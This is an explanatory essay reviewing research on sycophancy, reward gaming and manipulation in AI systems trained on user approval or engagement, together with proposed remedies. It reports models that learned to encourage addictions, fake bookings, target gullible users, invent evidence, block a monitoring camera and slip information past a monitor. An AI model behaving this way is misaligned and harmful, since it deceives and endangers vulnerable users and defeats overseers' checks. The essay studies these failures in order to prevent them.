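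In a simplified version with invented numbers, a woman finds 5 good posts on each visit to a site. Each is worth 3 points to her, and reading any post takes time worth 1 point elsewhere, so the good posts leave her 10 points ahead. The remaining posts are worth nothing, but each time she is about to stop, she reads one more on impulse with probability p. On average she reads p/(1 − p) extra posts and loses 1 point on each.

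If p is 0.5, she reads 6 posts and the visit is worth 9 points. If the company makes the feed more tempting and p rises to 0.9, she reads 14 posts and the visit is worth 1 point. At 0.92 the visit is worth −1.5 points, and her considered self would be better off deleting the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily until she suddenly left. If it had instead kept p at 0.5 and doubled the number of good posts, she would have read 11 posts and the visit would have been worth 19 points. Engagement rises in both cases, so the company cannot tell from engagement which kind of change it has made.

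Researchers can also ask users directly what they would like to see, as Smitha Milli and colleagues did in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Twitter (now X). They compared the posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with the most recent posts from the accounts each user followed. The ranking showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users reported that these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose for them, but this finding doesn't extend to the rest of the feed. A preference stated in a survey can also be wrong.

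Milli and colleagues then explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry and hostile content but tended to favour posts that users already agreed with. Asking users for a considered opinion corrected some effects of impulse, but possibly not the taste for agreement that sycophantic chatbots satisfy. Giving a thumbs-up is also more deliberate than continuing to scroll, yet these ratings still favoured the conversations in which Claude had told people what they wanted to believe.

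### When is comfort what a person needs?

People can have a real interest in being comforted. A woman whose dog has died may ask a chatbot whether she should have gone to the vet sooner, and that evening she may need comfort rather than an exact estimate of the animal's chances. Sharma and colleagues accept that in an acute crisis a person's immediate safety should come before their independence of judgment. They also point out that adults sometimes choose to defer to others, and that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to do so. A tired parent who knowingly asks Claude to plan the week's meals may really want to hand over the decision.

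This defence is weaker when people think they are getting an honest opinion. "You did nothing wrong" is much more reassuring from a friend who would have objected if you had than from someone who says it to everybody. The flattered participants who described their chatbot as objective apparently took its approval as evidence, but the researchers had instructed it to approve whatever the participants had done. People who want comfort can still enjoy such an answer after learning this, but those who wanted to know whether to apologise have not got what they asked for.

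The harm may also fade, or daily flattery might compound it. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do straight after one reply or conversation, not whether they later apologised or stayed on speaking terms. Evidence from longer use is thin. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI systems, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. These results don't show lasting harm, nor do they support the idea that what people like in the moment benefits them over time. A better test is to ask people again once they have seen the consequences, as *RLHS* did with simulated consultations.

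Another difficulty is that an outsider has to decide what serves a person. Personal conversations lack a right answer, so *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had 877 people in three samples read exchanges between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. Such readers can recognise flattery, but they don't know the other people in the user's life or what has happened between them. Reddit's voters have only the poster's account, and their verdicts reflect their community's norms. Cheng and colleagues found similar results with other human judges, but those judges did not know the people involved either.

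An AI classifier has even less information to work with. When Sharma and colleagues looked for users who treated Claude as an authority, one of the largest groups their classifier flagged was users ordering Claude to call them "Master". A classifier can also hardly tell a person who has stopped thinking for themselves from one who has thought the matter through and only wants help with the wording.

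These doubts matter most for disputes about values, where a reader who thinks someone should apologise may have different standards. They matter less when the user is wrong about a fact. Someone who thinks their neighbours are spying on them wants to know whether it is true, and we can see that a false confirmation fails them without a theory of what makes a life good. Yet the harmed users who kept giving Claude more thumbs-up than average were those whose false beliefs it had confirmed.

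## Can a system raise its score by working on the person?

A chatbot that confirms a man's suspicions about his neighbours is rewarded for a belief he already held. A system can also earn approval by changing the person who gives it. Suppose a customer asks a travel agent for a flight to New York while the agent's booking system is down. The agent can claim to have booked the flight, which hides the failure, or praise the customer's taste in cities, which is flattery. The agent can also talk about how miserable New York is in November until the customer no longer wants to go. The customer then has no complaint, although the agent booked nothing and told no lie about the booking.

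A system manipulates a person when it raises its score by changing their beliefs, feelings or preferences in ways they would not endorse if they understood them. The customer might thank an agent who warned of a real blizzard, but not one who mentioned the weather because the computer was broken. A manipulated person, unlike someone fooled by a hidden error, may know exactly what the system did and still judge or act on it in a state of mind that the system produced to raise its score.

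### Does manipulation need intent?

Unlike the travel agent, a trained policy may not have a motive in any ordinary sense. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes definitions for terms in the European Union's AI law, and it includes intent in its definition of purposeful manipulation. It borrows a test under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The test separates purposeful from incidental manipulation. Under it, a website that happens to show gloomy weather reports beside its flights is not purposefully manipulating customers, even if the reports put them off.

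*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests a way to avoid having to find intent in the machine. A court could consider the aims of the designers or the product, or ask only whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence cases. Foreseeing the effect requires knowing when a system gains by influencing people. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends on what they do. A system whose outputs barely affect anyone will probably have no such incentive.

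Incentives and effects are the more useful test of manipulation in systems trained on approval, because trial and error can produce it without any plan. Secrecy is an imperfect sign, because a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees what is going on, as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* points out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, which fits the travel agent but not an open guilt trip.

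### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, presented at ICLR 2025. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. It held conversations of one or two turns with simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups, then repeated this with new conversations until the ratings levelled off.

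The conversations covered four settings, with about 128,000 different openings written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as to drink, gamble or steal | To encourage the desire, sometimes with advice on how to act on it |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To confirm bookings that did not exist, talk users out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
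| Advice on risky acts | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In a therapy-style conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it to buy more cards. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. She had already thought of the plan and wanted permission, so the answer was a very dangerous form of flattery. The political answers are also flattery, while the false booking confirmations hide the real outcome.

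The clearest case of working on the person is the risky-advice setting. One user wondered whether online bingo was a safe way to relax or might lead to worse gambling. After the model replied, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the user was to try bingo, and the simulation used that estimate to decide at random whether they did. Users who took the risk had a good time and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model could raise its score by changing what the user did next. In the booking setting, it also learned to discourage a trip by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

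Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values. A simulated user that exists for two turns can hardly undergo such changes.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This is surprising because the training method explored only by random sampling, and the original model almost always behaved well, except in some of the risky-advice conversations. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

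### One answer for the trusting, another for everyone else

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy training with a mixture of users. Notes at the start of each conversation described some users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Only the first group rewarded harmful answers. Even when that group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their addictions while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

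Being few in number does not protect vulnerable users, as an invented example shows. Suppose dependent gamblers rate encouragement to gamble 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If 2% of users are dependent, a model that gives everyone sound advice scores 7.92 on average, and one that encourages everyone scores 2.14. A model that encourages only the dependent users scores 8.02, a small gain that nothing in the score offsets.

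But the model needs to recognise these users. With the same numbers, encouragement raises the expected score only when the chance that a user is dependent exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. If only 2% of users are dependent, a clue must be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to reach that threshold. The notes in the experiment were that strong. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations may hold similar information, though it would rarely be so clear.

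In follow-up tests with other clues, half of the users were dependent, which made targeting much easier. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster when the only clue to dependence was whether a user liked red or blue than when the notes described people as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. When all users began with identical messages, so that the model could tell them apart only by talking to them, it gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with dependent users and 20% of conversations with the others. Imperfect targeting therefore also harmed users who would never have rewarded the harmful answers.

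Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before replying, to see how it justified such answers. In one comparison, the user was a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine and was so exhausted that he feared losing his job. When the notes described him as overly dependent, the model reasoned that it should validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, and told him to take a small dose. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it urged him not to relapse.

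By the planning test, the first answer looks intentional. But the instructions pushed the model hard to state its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Most of the harmful answers came with a claim that they served the user's well-being, a pattern the paper compares to motivated reasoning in people. The restaurant owner gets the same bad advice whether this reasoning led to the answer or only justified it afterward.

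### Why the safeguards and tests fell short

Mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions explained that the user could not see the failure and that hiding errors was deception. It had enough information to detect this subtler steering but failed to do so. In the therapy-talk setting, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

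Standard sycophancy tests mostly failed to detect the change. One measures whether the model's accuracy shifts when the user suggests an answer to a quiz question. Another measures whether the model's feedback becomes more positive when the user says they like or dislike a poem or an argument. Neither covers cases like a dependent gambler asking for permission. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training had rewarded harmful answers, and when only 2% had, they did not differ from the original model's. Models also trained on safety examples could score better than the original while still behaving harmfully in therapy talk.

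A developer could catch much of the open encouragement by checking replies to conversations like those used in training. Outside testers usually don't have those conversations, so their tests may never include the clue that triggers the behaviour.

### Would real people reward this?

The main objection to the experiment is that no real person gave any of the ratings. They came from a language model told to rate replies as a gullible person would, so they reflect only the researchers' idea of such a person. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the simulation were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that are always enjoyable. They reply that they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does, and that a small minority of exploitable users would be enough for it to happen.

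This reply is strongest for therapy talk, where the researchers tested small minorities of users. The high ratings for potentially disempowering Claude conversations also suggest that some real users behave this way. The reply is weaker for risky advice, where the researchers did not test a mixture of users and only suggest that a model could find the few who would enjoy the risk. The false bookings don't depend on gullibility, because no user could see the error when giving a rating. But a real traveller would find out at the airport, while the simulation ended after the rating.

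### Winning over an audience

Competition gives companies another reason to train for influence. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who each chose between two versions. In one form of training, the models imitated the winning version. In another, called text feedback, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check their new texts for misconduct.

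The next table gives the percentage of texts with each fault before and after training with text feedback. Its last two columns give the relative change for two simulated audiences, averaged over both models and both kinds of training.

| Fault | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after | Change, audience with biographies | Change, audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
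| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91, 1.27 | 2.28, 2.60 | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70, 7.23 | 5.08, 6.41 | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69, 29.87 | 23.02, 24.97 | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66, 4.79 | 7.78, 5.53 | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Harmful encouragement on social media | 1.60, 1.86 | 0.98, 1.37 | +22.1% | −5.7% |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation that El and Zou emphasise is Qwen's result on social media. Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against the original model's, and the share containing disinformation rose from under 2% to nearly 5%. Llama's posts also won more often, but contained less disinformation than before. Some of the other headline figures are paired with figures from different runs. For example, the 4.9-point gain in vote share comes from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation quoted alongside it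 comes from Qwen.

With the demographic profiles, election statements gained more votes on average than they did with the biographies, but disinformation did not rise on average. Training for approval can therefore succeed without adding falsehoods. Whether it adds them depends on the model and on what its audience rewards. Populist language increased with both audiences, but it is weaker evidence of misconduct than an invented fact because it can express an opinion that voters sincerely share.

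### Persuasion with a penalty for cheating

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) made the reward depend directly on a change in belief. Their models played the prosecutor in cases heard at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three rounds to convince a simulated juror, who reported the probability of guilt after each round. Apart from a small bonus for the right format, the reward was the final probability minus the starting one.

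Training raised the average shift in a sceptical juror who started at 10% from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. One prosecutor cited a handwritten note and a pub surveillance video that were not in the evidence. The models also put more pressure on the juror, for example by announcing how likely guilt now was.

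The researchers had told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Believing in the video was therefore the correct response, so the experiment rewarded lying more reliably than a real courtroom would. Invented evidence and logical argument were both associated with larger shifts, and the reward did not distinguish between them.

Some of the inventions may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues found that, as training went on, the models got worse at identifying which of their own invented claims were false. The researchers then trained them to identify fabrications almost perfectly, but the models used about as many forbidden tactics as before, probably because the reward still favoured those tactics.

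The best remedy combined three measures. The instructions listed 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones. Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated 614 clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini. During it, they lost 0.3 points for each kind of forbidden tactic that an AI judge found, so the reward became

final probability − starting probability − 0.3 × (number of kinds of forbidden tactic used).

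A prosecutor who honestly moves the juror's belief from 10% to 60% scores 0.5, but the penalty for inventing one piece of evidence reduces that to 0.2. After 200 training steps, combining this penalty with instructions and clean examples had cut the number of forbidden tactics per trial by 72.1% for the smaller model and 60.5% for the larger. The models became less persuasive than those trained on belief alone, but were still more persuasive than before training. Without the penalty, instructions and clean examples helped at first, but the models soon went back to forbidden tactics.

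Most of the improvement came from less coercion, and distortion of the facts was harder to remove. The formula may be part of the reason, because it counts each kind of tactic only once per trial. A prosecutor who has invented one witness can therefore invent five more without a further penalty.

The list of tactics is another weak point because it permits time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and priming, which it describes as often unconscious. Many people would not endorse being influenced in these ways if they understood what was happening, so a model could avoid every penalty and still manipulate them. The remedy also needs a judge that can recognise the forbidden tactics, and the filter in the booking experiment failed at a similar task.

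### Evidence from real people

Of the three training experiments, only El and Zou's tested a trained model's influence on real people, and only for sales. Participants read pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and the other after training with text feedback, and said which made them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is close to its success rate with the simulated customers, so skills learned on a simulated audience can also work on real people.

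Misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in a thousand, far too little to explain a gain of six points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as clearer or livelier writing, and buyers may not object to that.

In the courtroom study, people's only role was to review the AI judge's verdicts on 30 trials. They agreed with 95% of the verdicts, although seeing them first may have influenced their answers. No human juror heard about the surveillance video, and a human juror might well have asked to see it.

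*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Shen et al.) reports measurable short-term changes in users' beliefs after everyday advice conversations with AI systems that had a hidden aim. These systems were set up to manipulate, so the result does not show that training on approval would produce a manipulative system.

Williams and colleagues also point to real cases in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable people to do serious harm. The best-known cases they found happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback or engagement. In one case, published screenshots looked much like the replies in their experiments. This may be a coincidence. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same chatbot's replies to vulnerable users before and after training on user feedback or engagement.

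## Can a system be given no reason to change what people want?

The filter in the booking experiment and the penalty in the courtroom study both needed a judge who could recognise manipulation. Another approach is to choose an objective that gives the system nothing to gain by changing what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight possible objectives. They found that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

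### When the standard can move

Most reinforcement learning uses a model called a Markov decision process. At each step, the system acts, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgments. An action can now change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The same step can therefore be bad by a person's current standards but good by their later ones.

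If one policy is best by every standard the person could come to have, the designer has no dilemma. Otherwise the designer has to decide which standard counts, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one 100.

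A constructed example shows how much the choice of standard matters. A person now values activity A at 5 and activity B at 3. A system can persuade them to value A at 0 and B at 8 instead. The person then does one of the two activities.

| What happens | Value by initial preferences | Value by final preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion, then A | 5 | 5 |
| No persuasion, then B | 3 | 3 |
| Persuasion, then B | 3 | 8 |
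| Persuasion, then A | 5 | 0 |

Persuasion followed by B scores 8 by the person's final preferences, compared with 5 for A without persuasion. By their initial preferences it scores only 3, compared with the same 5, so judging by initial preferences rules it out. But that standard doesn't penalise persuasion itself. If the system persuades the person and they do A anyway, the outcome still scores 5, although they no longer get anything out of A.

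Suppose A is football with friends, B is playing slot machines, and the persuasion is a month of flattering messages from a casino. Most people would want to judge the outcome by the person's initial preferences. Now suppose A is watching television, B is playing the piano, and the persuasion is a course of lessons the person would welcome. The numbers are the same, but judging by initial preferences would now rule out the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. A designer therefore can't choose between the standards from the numbers alone.

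One fix is to count the person's wish to change. If they now value learning the piano at 4, lessons followed by B score 3 + 4 = 7 by their initial preferences, which is more than 5. Carroll and colleagues suggest this kind of extension because their model cannot directly represent a preference about one's own future preferences. But it helps only people who already want to change. Someone who has never heard a piano may see no value in lessons they would later be very glad they took.

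### Eight rules for choosing a standard

The table lists the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compared, with some of the names simplified.

| Rule | Whose standard counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Changing people pays if the system plans far enough ahead |
| Final | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person's at the start | The system holds people to old preferences, or even drives them away from those preferences |
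| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had at each moment without the system | The system cannot aim to improve on that course, and some influence still pays |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Short-sighted | The person's now, with later steps ignored | Influence that pays at once still pays, and the system is less capable |
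| Privileged | One that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can lead people away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every one the person could come to have | Doing nothing is often the only option |

Existing systems roughly follow some of these rules. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time uses something like the real-time rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Under this rule, exposing Bob three times brings −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for chatbots to the final rule, because evaluators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

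Under the initial rule, a system can't raise its score by changing what a person wants, because the standard is fixed. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one and to pull him back if he loses interest. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because Bob would keep asking for the same things.

The other problem is that satisfying an old preference may require changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. Derek's initial preferences favor making him a poet and keeping him at it, even though he would then value each further step at −10. So a system that ignores changes in preferences can still have an incentive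 to cause them.

Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, unambiguous improvement. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as well as the system doing nothing by every standard the person could come to have. The system then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy beats by one standard without doing worse by another. In the constructed example, suppose the person does A if left alone. Persuasion followed by B fails because it scores 3 against 5 by the person's initial preferences, so the system should do nothing. If the wish for piano lessons counts for 4, the lessons qualify. They score 7 against 5 by the initial preferences and, provided the person doesn't come to regret them, at least 8 against 0 by the final ones. The rule therefore lets the system do more when the score includes people's wishes about their own development.

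These results come from small invented cases, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every possible reward function and how the person moves between them. Real designers know far less, so their task is harder. Carroll and colleagues say that a straightforward solution may not exist, but their comparison does not prove that no good rule exists.

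### Planning as if people will not change

Researchers first developed some of the technical remedies for a different problem, in which an AI agent tampers with the program that calculates its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analysed when an agent has a reason to do this. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its reward. Rewriting the reward program meets both conditions for a sufficiently capable agent.

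The remedy is current-reward optimisation. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes an agent that simulates where each possible plan would lead and scores those futures with its current reward function. The agent no longer gains anything by rewriting that function, because the new version never scores the plan. Likewise, a salesman whose bonus depended on what customers wanted when they entered the shop would earn nothing by talking someone who came for a charger into wanting a new phone.

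This method assumes that the agent can predict the results of its plans and knows its current reward function. If that function is meant to represent a person's preferences, the agent needs an accurate record of them. Freezing the record also brings back the problems of the initial rule. Everitt and colleagues found that one version of the agent would avoid its user to preserve its initial reward function. Judged by its current reward function, the agent should prevent a change that would make it act against that function later. An assistant built this way might avoid conversations that could change its user's mind.

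Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat current-reward optimisation as a special case of a broader method. They call a part of the world delicate, such as a person's political beliefs, if it is hard to say what would be good for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The designer draws a diagram of how the agent's actions lead to reward, with arrows from causes to effects, and removes the arrows through which those actions could affect the delicate part. Training then rewards the agent only for results it achieves by other paths.

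To calculate this reward, the designer must estimate what the delicate part would be like without the agent's influence. The simplest choice is to hold it at its current value. The designer can also predict how it usually develops, or simulate how it would develop under a trusted policy. In the constructed example, holding preferences at their current value makes B worth 3 even after persuasion, so the agent has no reason to persuade anyone.

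Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path would earn 10 points, but a person is standing on it, and the long path earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the short path, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. In a version where the agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by chance and then took the short path, which raised its average score to 1.43.

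They also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. All three ways of estimating uninfluenced preferences reduced the drift in users' tastes compared with ordinary training, with similar accuracy. But tastes drifted even when the recommender picked articles at random.

The random recommender had no incentive to change anyone, so the result shows the method's main assumption. Removing the incentive makes people safe only if accidental influence rarely harms them, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Stability might fail if the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them. A path-specific recommender would have no incentive to radicalise the user, but it would still show those articles.

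The method also requires someone to decide which parts of a person are delicate, and to observe them well enough to predict how they will change. Over more than one step, experiments alone cannot measure the effects the calculation requires, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions.

### Putting a price on changed preferences

A designer can also penalize a system for influencing what people want, which at least covers accidental influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it could predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They also had to decide which changes were acceptable, so they chose two rough standards of safety: users' initial preferences and the preferences users would develop if they saw random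 content.

The new objective summed three scores for each item a user chose, instead of imposing an explicit penalty. The first score was the item's value according to the user's preferences at the time, which is the usual measure of engagement. The other two were its value according to the user's initial preferences and according to the preferences that random content would have produced. A recommender that has changed someone's tastes does well on the first score but badly on the other two.

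Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The "long-term" recommenders in the table used reinforcement learning to plan ahead, while the "short-term" ones maximised the score for the next step.

| Standard used to score the chosen items | Long-term, ordinary | Long-term, penalised | Short-term, ordinary | Short-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.71 | 6.20 |
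| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | 1.99 | 3.61 |
| Preferences after random content | −1.09 | 4.57 | 2.01 | 3.10 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 9.69 | 12.90 |

The ordinary long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its value to users was slightly negative by their original standards. It had moved them towards tastes that were easier to serve. The penalty cut its engagement by about 30% and more than doubled the sum. The increase in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. The drop in engagement is more informative, because it shows how much engagement a company would have to give up.

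A real company could not look up its users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term recommenders on predicted users instead, the penalised recommender still did far better on the true sum, scoring 15.52 to the ordinary one's 3.36. But the prediction model estimated the ordinary recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company that relied on the model would have ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated the damage done by the ordinary one.

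The designers deliberately built the simulation to reward manipulation, by making users with some tastes easier to predict than users with others. They also had to assume a formula for how users choose items. Random content is a doubtful stand-in for what people would see without a recommender, and the penalty discourages good changes in preferences as well as bad ones.

A fixed penalty for changing people's preferences can also be too small, because it deters a system less as the system gets better at changing them. In the constructed example, suppose that the person's preferences would have stayed the same without the system. Doing A scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 under this objective, and persuasion followed by B scores 8 + 3 + 3 = 14, so the system does A and leaves the person's preferences alone. If better persuasion could raise the final value of B to 10, persuasion followed by B would score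 16, and the system would choose it.

### How far ahead should a system look?

The long-term recommender did more harm than the short-term one, so one possible remedy is to train systems to ignore the future. Influence often takes time to raise a system's total reward. Suppose the person in the constructed example does one activity a day, and persuading them takes ten days in which they enjoy nothing. Each day afterwards is worth 8 instead of 5. Under the real-time rule, a system that plans 26 days ahead gets 128 from persuading the person and 130 from leaving them alone. If it plans 27 days ahead, it gets 136 from persuading them and 135 from leaving them alone. Carroll and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that, in a simple class of cases with no way back to the old preferences, influence always yields a higher total over a long enough period if the changed person is easier to please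 on average.

A short view has the opposite weakness when the drawbacks of influence come later. For example, an honest headline might get 2 clicks a day indefinitely, while clickbait gets 3 today and, because readers lose trust, 1 a day after that. A system that maximizes only today's clicks chooses clickbait. One that maximizes clicks over three days chooses the honest headline, which gets 6 clicks to clickbait's 5. YouTube explored recommenders that look further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

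Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with approval from someone who does look ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that later follows from it. MONA rewards it only for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval of the step.

The system can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. It has no incentive to take steps that set up a later trick. The method assumes that the overseer can judge single steps and that the approval doesn't depend on their actual results.

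In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests, so its measured reward was high but its programs did badly on tests it had not seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better, although the feedback on each step was the same. The researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and this may have affected how it learned.

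Another test used a grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box, then earned reward for both boxes. This fooled the camera as the robot hand had, but with an extra step of preparation, and the MONA agent did not learn to do it. But when the approval was less accurate, an agent had to plan further ahead to do the task. In a third setting, a model learned to get forbidden information past a monitor under ordinary training but not under MONA, unless approval depended on simulated outcomes.

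None of these tests involved a person whose preferences could change, so their relevance to persuasion is indirect. MONA should remove a companion app's reward for spending weeks making a user dependent so that the user will buy something later. It would do much less about the behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced, because those conversations lasted one or two turns and a gambler can reward encouragement immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot cure sycophancy. The system also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving its current step.

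A MONA system would also fail to learn excellent strategies that people can't recognise in advance, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for later systems whose tricks people could no longer detect. For the systems of early 2025, they advised developers to improve their monitoring first rather than use MONA.

### Which influence is legitimate?

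The main objection to all these remedies is that help almost always influences people. A good teacher changes what pupils enjoy, and a therapist who left every preference alone would be a poor one. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) says that people, as social animals, rely on each other's influence, and it treats the distinction between benign and malign influence as key. The designer draws that distinction beforehand, by deciding what counts as delicate, which changes are safe, or what the overseer should approve, because neither a causal diagram nor a measure of changed tastes supplies it.

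Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also argue that people often have no settled preferences for a system to leave alone. They cite experiments in which a medical treatment appealed more to people who heard its survival rate than to those who heard its death rate. People also express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. The "initial preferences" that several remedies hold fixed therefore depend partly on how the designer asked about them.

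This difficulty is more serious for some preferences than for others. According to research that Kanwal and Tran cite, making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain. A parent's wish to see more of their children is therefore a more stable baseline than a taste for one kind of video over another, which is the kind of preference recommenders mostly deal with.

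Kanwal and Tran propose judging how preferences develop over time. People's values should remain coherent, rest on sound beliefs and be ones they endorse on reflection, and the system should leave people more capable and protect them from manipulation. These criteria separate the casino from the piano lessons better than any comparison of values before and after, because the two cases differ in how the change came about. The learner knows what the lessons are for and can stop going, while the casino's messages work best on people who don't notice their effect. But someone still has to apply the criteria, and a person's endorsement on reflection is weak evidence if the system has also shaped the reflection.

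Users' ratings may not help much with this. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI adviser changed people's behaviour when it tailored its help to their context. The researchers detected no change in how participants rated the AI, but participants did report feeling more influenced. Asking directly about influence therefore revealed something that the ratings did not. The experiment tested influence, not the remedies, but it suggests that a developer who relies on complaints may not learn of such influence for a long time.

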